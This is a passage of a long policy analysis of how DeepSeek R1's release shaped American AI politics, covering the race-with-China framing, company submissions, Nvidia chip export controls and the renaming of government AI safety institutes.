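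The United States then built new institutions quickly. In February 1958 the defence department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. Congress created NASA that summer, and it opened on 1 October. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion over four years into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

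Sputnik also encouraged a mistaken belief among politicians and some intelligence analysts that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, fewer than the United States. Eisenhower had doubted the gap but could not explain why without revealing secret spy flights.

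R1 surprised Americans in much the same way as Sputnik. In both cases, a rival that many Americans thought of as an imitator did something ordinary people could check for themselves. Specialists were less surprised than the public, and people who already wanted more spending had a new argument for it.

The Sputnik comparison is much weaker as a description of the contest. The Soviet Union was first into orbit, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI had introduced o1 and a month after it had shown o3. Soviet engineers kept their rocket secret, whereas DeepSeek published its weights and its method, so American companies could use both the same week. The rocket that launched Sputnik was also being developed as a weapon, while R1 brought no new military ability that anyone identified at the time.

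The Intercept (2019) also objected to an earlier round of space-race talk about AI, because nobody had said what beating China would consist of. The moon landing gave the space race a clear finish line. Schumer said that America "won" that race and named AGI as the prize in the new one, but people who work on AI do not agree on what AGI is or how a country would know it had got there first. Without an agreed finish line, no result can end the race, so anyone who wants to keep spending can continue to use it as a reason.

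The missile gap is the most useful part of the comparison, though the two cases differ. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, whereas nobody in 1960 could count Soviet missiles from published sources. A large error about DeepSeek's abilities would therefore not have lasted long, and estimates soon settled on a lag of some months. A country's intentions are much harder to test. The belief most likely to prove false, as the missile gap did, is that the Chinese government was running a crash programme to reach AGI first. The Wire China argues that it does not appear to be doing so.

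### One event, several purposes

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem and opens a chance to change policy. R1 drew attention, but people disagreed about what the problem was. Some of their statements come from NBC News Clone's *Trump says China's DeepSeek AI 'should be a wake-up call'*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report that matches other accounts where they overlap.

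| Who | What R1 showed, in their view | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar, Republican chair of the House committee on China | China was using American technology to advance | Stronger export controls, quickly |
| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | DeepSeek still depended on advanced chips | Keep the controls, and perhaps add other rules |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The race would be very competitive | Fewer rules for American companies |
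| Chuck Schumer, Democratic leader in the Senate | China was catching up | Legislation and investment |
| Itamar Friedman, head of the start-up Qodo | Leading research needed fewer chips than people had thought | Public money for small companies and universities |

Hardly anyone in the table appears to have changed position because of R1. Moolenaar already wanted tighter controls before R1, and Sacks already wanted lighter regulation. Demands clashed even within the administration. On the same Monday, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan. Trager told Meyer that this was "in clear tension" with building data centres that need those chips. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, expected national security officials to be much less cheerful about DeepSeek than Trump and Andreessen had been.

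Sacks's argument bore most directly on safety. He said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI, which "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Both parts of this argument are weak. The order mainly required developers to report to the government, and while it was in force OpenAI built o1 and o3, which were ahead of anything in China when they appeared. Meyer also points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations of its own for AI companies.

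Before R1, an American executive had described China's rules in the opposite way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia AI, warning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Gupta presented China as regulating too heavily and the other speaker presented it as hardly regulating at all, yet both concluded that America should regulate less. Both may have been sincere, but their agreement suggests that the conclusion didn't depend much on how strictly China regulated AI.

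Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and chair of the *International AI Safety Report* published on 29 January, drew a different lesson. He told *The Guardian* that week that DeepSeek's progress meant a closer race, which he said was usually bad for safety. He reasoned that a developer that believes it is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind feels it has to speed up.

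Few of the politicians who were setting the tone took up his warning. In their statements in the first days, Trump, Schumer, Moolenaar, Warner, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Sacks described the dangers as economic decline, censorship, theft of technology and Chinese power. None of the six asked for more testing of advanced models or more research on controlling them, and Sacks mentioned safety rules only as a handicap. Schumer had run Senate forums on AI in 2023 that included discussion of its risks, but in January 2025 he described American innovation as his "north star" and did not mention those risks.

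### What the companies asked for in March

In February the White House invited comments on the action plan Trump had ordered, and more than 10,000 arrived by mid-March. The companies' submissions show how they used R1 in their arguments after several weeks to think about it.

OpenAI sent its comments on 13 March. It wanted federal protection from the many AI bills in state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It also asked for a legal right to train on copyrighted work, faster building of data centres and power supply, more use of AI by government agencies, and export policy that would spread American AI abroad. OpenAI cited DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was real but narrow and shrinking. It also called DeepSeek state-controlled and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington had shut out of American networks. By Transformer's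 count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. The clearest example is the copyright request, in which OpenAI, which newspapers and authors were then suing, told the White House that the race was effectively over without access to copyrighted work for training.

Anthropic, writing a week earlier, shared the sense of urgency. It predicted extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and it too wanted much more electricity and wider use of AI in government. But it asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20, better security at AI companies, and for the government to keep its ability to test models for national security risks. Anthropic used R1 as evidence of danger as well as competition. It said that in its own tests R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were plain.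 That was an argument for a government body that could test any powerful model, foreign or American, soon after release.

Google's submission was closer to OpenAI's. Google complained that policymakers had focused too much on AI's risks, asked for federal law to override state rules and for leeway to train on copyrighted material, and warned that some export controls unfairly burdened American cloud companies.

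The companies wanted most of this before R1. OpenAI's "economic blueprint" of 13 January had warned of investment flowing to China, and Amodei had called for stronger chip controls in *The Wall Street Journal* on 6 January. After R1, both companies had a better example to cite. Only one request, from Anthropic, drew on something particular to R1, because it was based on a test of the model. It shows that a company could also use R1's release to argue for safety resources.

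By May, both parties in the Senate shared the race framing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that this framing has led the United States to give up useful regulation, cites a hearing on 8 May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper also cites Biden's farewell address of 15 January, in which he called for safeguards and said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Both ideas were standard before R1, but it was the call to lead China that spread afterwards.

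### Two studies of the race story

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise a study of how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They compared official American documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers. One of their comparisons looks at how people wrote about the Nvidia chip in all four sources.

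| | Official view | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks, so controls should tighten | What DeepSeek would do to Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Chinese AI still depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software |

The two governments drew opposite conclusions from the same hardware, and each saw support for the policy it already had. Online enthusiasts were less interested in who was winning. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but also pointed out how dependent it was.

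Liu and Widder also describe a loop in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Their example is the weakened H800 chip. When a Chinese company does well with it, officials take the success as a reason for more controls. The same thing happened with computing power in general. R1 needed much less of it than people had assumed, yet neither the American nor the Chinese government lost interest in scale, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made energy and data centres more urgent.

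The loop convincingly explains how the framing sustains itself, but the evidence about the public is weaker. People who discuss AI chips on Reddit or Zhihu are not typical of either country, and labeling a large set of posts by their dominant view hides the disagreement among them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026), in *When the chips are down*, asked who had promoted the race story and what for. They traced its use through newspaper advertisements, company papers, lobbying and testimony to Congress. One of the four drew on that work for the article in Transformer, where the story serves a different purpose in each period:

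- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was there to answer for Facebook's misuse of personal data.
- Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.
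- Under Biden, researchers and foundations worried about AGI used it to support chip controls.
- In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against California's SB 1047 that used it to oppose safety testing.
- Under Trump, companies and officials used it to oppose regulation and, in Nvidia's case, to argue for selling more chips abroad.

People can use the story about losing to China to argue for either restricting chip sales or expanding them, so it gives little help in choosing between those policies. It mostly makes whatever the speaker wants sound urgent. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

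Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A similar passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

This research shows that many people who promoted the story stood to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that they caused the policies, since officials may have wanted the same things for their own reasons. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported several of the think tanks in the article. That is no reason to dismiss the article, which is open about the connection and criticizes those think tanks too.

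### The case that they meant it

Transformer concedes that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns, and there is good evidence for this. According to the Axios account, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes, Biden's officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was about keeping China from getting there first. Someone using the threat cynically would be expected to do the reverse. Amodei's sincerity is harder to judge, because tighter chip controls would help Anthropic against its Chinese rivals. But he had held his position for some time, and it follows from his view of how powerful AI will soon be, so he may well be sincere.

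They also had grounds. China's government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI. R1 showed that a Chinese company could get within months of the best American models using chips that the US government had tried to limit, and DeepSeek's founder had said he was aiming for AGI. Anyone who had dismissed Chinese AI as imitation was wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* says the same of people who had played down Chinese progress. One of the people it quotes replied that he had never denied that progress, and had said only that the report calling for a Manhattan Project gave no evidence that China was racing to AGI.

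His distinction is sound. R1 was strong evidence that China could compete and very little evidence of what its government was trying to do. Schumer, like many others, moved from capability to intent within a couple of sentences. The mistake could also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if Washington comes to believe the story, China may feel that it has to race, whatever it intended before.

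### Did the public agree?

Surveys suggest that most Americans accepted that there was a competition but did not want to give up safety rules to win it. Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, three months after the market fall. Most thought it important for the United States to be ahead, but 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties chose the rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this answer.

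An Axios Harris poll that May had a similar result, with 77% saying companies should take their time and get AI right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. R1 probably did not create this caution, because in a Pew survey from August 2024, before the release, nearly six in ten Americans already worried the government would do too little to regulate AI, while about two in ten worried it would do too much.

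Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and faster development, and the majority for rules might have been smaller if the alternative had been losing to China. Safety rules are also easier to support when nobody has described their drawbacks. But a lead of 80 to 9 is large enough that these effects probably wouldn't reverse it, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians adopted the race framing because voters demanded it. The people who brought that framing into policy after the stock market fall were mostly officials, executives and investors, many of whom had been making the same argument for years.

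## What R1 did to export controls

Within about two weeks of R1's release, some Washington think tanks had concluded that chip controls had failed, while others thought the controls had come too late to affect DeepSeek and needed tightening. The US government restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, allowed a far stronger one in December, and tightened the rules in late 2026 after a scandal at Nvidia. R1 probably contributed to the April restriction but had little to do with the tightening in 2026.

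### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on 29 January, argues against the controls. It says that American companies could solve problems by buying more chips, while Chinese engineers had to learn to use each chip better. On this argument, once China can also make advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the more efficient methods. Brookings adds that the controls could be evaded anyway, because smugglers sold restricted chips in China and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad.

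CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* takes the middle position that export controls cannot stop Chinese companies from innovating but will probably limit how many people those companies can serve. Answering questions for millions of users takes a lot of computing power even when training has become cheap.

The main reply is that the controls had hardly begun to work. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek acquired 10,000 A100s before any restrictions, and that the H800s it used for V3 performed as well as the restricted H100. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) argue that the controls first had a real effect in October 2023, when the government restricted the H800 too. Nvidia's next generation of chips had only just begun to reach American data centres when R1 came out, so Winter-Levy thought the American lead might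 widen again. Amodei added that the controls were not meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but not $100 billion.

The chips themselves offer a rough test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had about 60,000 from Nvidia. Multiplying its estimates by the processing score in the American rules shows roughly where DeepSeek's computing power came from:

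| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China? | Score per chip | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 | 4,992 | 11% |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | about 15,800 | 36% |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when R1 came out | 2,368 | 16% |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | about 15,800 | 36% |

On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the computing power came from chips that were probably legal when DeepSeek got them. So the controls had mostly not applied to DeepSeek, which supports RAND's reading. The H100s are the least certain part of the estimate. If DeepSeek owned any, they had been smuggled, but Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

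Stricter controls might not have stopped V3. RAND says DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. DeepSeek trained V3 in just under two months on about 2,000 H800s. At RAND's ratio, the same work would have taken about a year on 2,000 H20s, or two months on nearly 14,000 of them. The difference would probably have been smaller in practice, because the H20 has faster memory and Nvidia did not slow its connections to other chips. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 30,000 H20s, DeepSeek could have trained V3 under the stricter rules, but at a higher price and with fewer chips left for experiments.

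Scarcity probably made DeepSeek somewhat more efficient, since its engineers put a lot of work into getting around the H800's slow connections. Sheehan also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was likely a side effect of the controls. But RAND notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months for 12 years. Those 18 halvings amount to a 262,000-fold reduction, most of which came before the chip controls. RAND also argues that if having fewer chips led to better research, small start-ups would be ahead of companies with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Brookings has a good explanation of what DeepSeek chose to work on, but it doesn't show that China gained more from the controls than it lost.

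The claim that computing power still limits Chinese developers has held up well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said before R1's release that the embargo on advanced chips was his main problem. In February 2025, with R1 at the height of its popularity, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from developers for nearly three weeks because it was short of server capacity. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. In December, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that V3.2, a later model, had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

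Other Chinese developers have described the same problem. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot reportedly expected that losing them entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. Companies that are behind have a reason to blame a lack of chips, but these accounts come from several developers over more than two years, and DeepSeek's customers saw the shortage too.

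Epoch AI's estimates, however, don't clearly show that the shortage has widened the gap. Computing power may matter less than supporters of the controls believe, or Chinese companies may have got enough of it through smuggling and overseas rental. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. R1 is strong evidence against what Winter-Levy calls the most optimistic theory, that controls could prevent China from training any highly capable model, but much weaker evidence against the more modest theory that they slow China down and limit how widely its companies can offer AI.

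### From the first bills to the H20 restriction

Members of Congress first targeted DeepSeek itself. On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China, and conducting American AI research or investment there. Critics pointed out that his wording could make downloading R1 a crime. A week later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a much narrower bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

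By June, lawmakers were targeting Chinese AI in general. Newsday describes a bipartisan bill to keep AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Opening a hearing that day, Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, spoke of "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. These measures protect government data but don't affect what DeepSeek can build.

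Moolenaar's committee published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and shaping answers to suit the Communist Party, and said the company had probably copied American models through distillation. It also said that DeepSeek relied on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and called for stronger export controls and better enforcement.

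The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, the day before the committee's report, and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

R1 probably helped bring about the H20 restrictions, even though officials didn't cite it. Reasoning models need more computing power each time someone uses them, and the H20 handles this work well. RAND and Amodei both called for restrictions on the H20 after R1, as did Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, in late January. Biden's officials had already considered the idea, so R1 strengthened the case for an existing proposal. The restrictions lasted three months and are the clearest case of R1 helping to tighten chip controls.

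### Selling chips to win the race

The diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme for chips, required most companies to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and from American allies. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation and treat friendly countries as second-class, reasons that had little to do with whether China was catching up.

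Dropping the rule caused confusion about who could still buy chips. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without the required licences. On 31 May 2026, a year after the rule was dropped, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces this requirement to 2023, so the bureau was restating an existing requirement that some sellers may have thought was gone.

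In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all. The following month Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales as a way to win the race. They argued that if Chinese developers kept building on Nvidia's chips and software, China would stay dependent on American technology, and Huawei would lose revenue it could use to develop better chips.

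On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, with a 25% share for the government. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H100's. That is 6.7 times the H20's score and more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which the 2023 rules required a licence. In January, Winter-Levy had doubted that Trump would respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy better American chips.

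The Justice Department announced a case against H200 smugglers on the same day. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, Schumer quotes the department's own warning that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote Trump's decision into its rules by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users.

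Anthropic used the race to argue for the opposite policy. At the June hearing, its co-founder Jack Clark said the competition "fundamentally runs on compute" and urged Congress to strengthen export controls. Amodei later compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Each company stood to gain from the policy it favoured.

Much of the disagreement depends on what holds Huawei back. If Huawei lacks customers, every Nvidia sale in China weakens it, as Sacks claimed. But if it can't make enough good chips, it will sell whatever it makes, and Nvidia's sales simply add to China's total. RAND's evidence from early 2025 suggests that supply is the constraint. TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of chip dies for Huawei in breach of the controls, and Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as good as the one before it. Sacks and Lutnick's argument for selling also required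 Beijing to accept dependence on American chips, but China's 2017 plan had already listed high-end chips as a weakness to overcome. On this evidence their argument was weak, though Huawei may have improved since.

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and that Congress left it out of that year's defence act. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He still held that the world's AI should run on American technology, but now also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act aimed to do.

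### Distillation, rented chips and the defence bill

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models through distillation. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. The numbers come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and outsiders can't check them.

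Anthropic argued that these campaigns strengthened the case for chip controls, because a company needs chips to train on what it copies. Distillation does require chips, but it can take far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. If Chinese developers were copying on this scale, chip controls alone would be a poor way to hold them back, and American companies would also have to monitor their own customers for copying.

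Renting chips was a more direct way around the controls. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that committees had added three other chip measures to the annual defence bill by July, and that Beijing objected. One was Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

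In November news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, and lawmakers were asking whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang has testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Lawmakers and campaigners told The Straits Times that Congress was now more likely to pass chip legislation (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

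On 15 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing score of 12 million, which equals about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

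The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres to stop operators from splitting the work. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

The defence bill could add three more sets of restrictions. Faisal describes them as follows:

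| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules |

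Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal says this was the last approval the measures needed to go into the bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Later that day Huang told Scott's committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

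R1 played a small and indirect part in this. The House vote and the July measures came before the scandal, so the scandal mostly sped up work already under way. Nvidia had meanwhile stopped selling H200s under licence, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Fear of losing the race does not seem to have been enough to tighten controls, because in 2025, when that fear was fresh, the administration dropped the diffusion rule, brought back the H20 and approved the H200.

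### Are chip controls a safety measure?

Chip controls can improve safety only indirectly, and the most common argument that they do is that a longer lead leaves time for caution.

Amodei made a different argument in his post on DeepSeek, about national power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

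Amodei made the safety argument for export controls three months later, in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to mature before AI became extremely powerful. He thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for this research without letting China overtake them. So far the lead has been shorter, averaging seven months according to Epoch AI, though it might have been shorter still without controls.

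A more serious objection is that chip rules don't require the leading company to use the time for safety, either by slowing down or by spending more on safety research. Much of the competition is between American companies, and a company that is months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of an American rival. Supporters can reply that a lead makes safety rules easier to pass, since opponents of laws such as California's SB 1047 keep warning that China would overtake the United States. This is plausible, but it depends on politicians wanting to use the lead that way, and those who called for controls in the weeks after R1 mostly talked about winning.

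Controls may also make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, as the Cairo Review essay argues. At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. CSIS adds that broad controls push third countries towards China. However, in November 2024, while the chip controls were in force, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. And when Washington loosened the controls in 2025, no agreement on AI safety followed that year. Chip controls probably damage trust somewhat, but they don't make agreements impossible, and selling more chips hasn't been enough to produce them.

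Export controls do little about models that are already public, such as R1. They might help more with future models, because officials who know where large numbers of chips are could one day check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit training. The Chip Security Act could be a start, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which give smugglers time to move chips if they can predict the date, and it allows up to a year before exported chips need any security mechanism. Rehman has no legal training, but random inspections are standard practice in nuclear arms control because their dates can't be predicted.

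Export law can also restrict American developers directly. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for several weeks. The diffusion rule's control on closed model weights would have been a standing restriction of this kind, but the department removed that control in November 2026, in the same document that tightened Chinese companies' access to chips.

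## What happened to government safety policy

By the end of July 2025, the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of the American AI safety institute, given it the job of comparing foreign models with American ones, and published an AI action plan focused on winning a race. R1 probably explains much of the interest in testing Chinese models, but most of the other changes would probably have happened without it. Two states passed binding safety rules despite warnings about China.

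The table checks R1's part in each change, with the market fall of 27 January as the cut-off.

| Change | Under way before 27 January? | Cites China or DeepSeek? | Likely without R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit turns away from safety | Yes, since mid-2024 | No | Yes |
| Britain renames its safety institute | Partly | No | Probably |
| American institute becomes CAISI | Partly | Only "adversary" systems | Probably, perhaps with less work on foreign models |
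| AI Action Plan | Yes, ordered on 23 January | China | Yes, for the most part |
| CAISI tests DeepSeek's models | No | Both | Probably not |
| Attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws | As an idea | China, in supporters' arguments | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in outline | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, as a draft | No | Yes |

### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, two weeks after the market fall. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) counted participants from over 100 countries. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain's government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. *Paris AI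 Action Summit* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group, says the organisers left AI safety to side events.

France had made that choice well before R1. In July 2024, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the hosts had already given less priority to misuse and loss of control, preferring to promote openness and innovation, partly in opposition to the American and British focus on security. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, explained the change of name in an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. She thought talk of safety tended to dwell on risks and stop people from "being on the front foot". Her team moved the Bletchley topics into "trust in AI", one of five themes.

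R1 may still have affected the mood. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political scientist Rob Reich says French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek's breakthrough shifted the focus from risk to opportunity. That plausibly describes what people talked about in Paris, since R1 was the best publicity open models had ever had. But R1 can't explain the summit's agenda, which France had chosen half a year earlier.

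JD Vance, the American vice president, gave the best-remembered speech on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company.

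Vance named neither China nor DeepSeek, though he attacked authoritarian regimes that steal AI and export cheap, subsidised technology, and told his audience to be wary of any deal that seemed too good to be true. DeepSeek's free app was at the top of the charts, so many listeners must have thought of it. But he was defending a policy that Trump had set on 23 January. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, used R1 in its arguments, yet even its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* presents the speech as the end of a one-month correction that began when Trump revoked Biden's order.

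Adamson and Madhani report in *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, its economic effects, and the need for democracies to stay ahead.

### New names for two safety institutes

On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. He also set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would otherwise stay the same, and it kept testing advanced models and studying how people might lose control of them.

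He did not give DeepSeek as a reason. The British government had already turned towards growth on 13 January, a week before R1's release, when it published a plan to attract AI investment. The new name also suited the government's wish for good relations with Trump. Because it came three days after Vance's speech, it looked like a gesture to Washington, although nobody has shown that it was.

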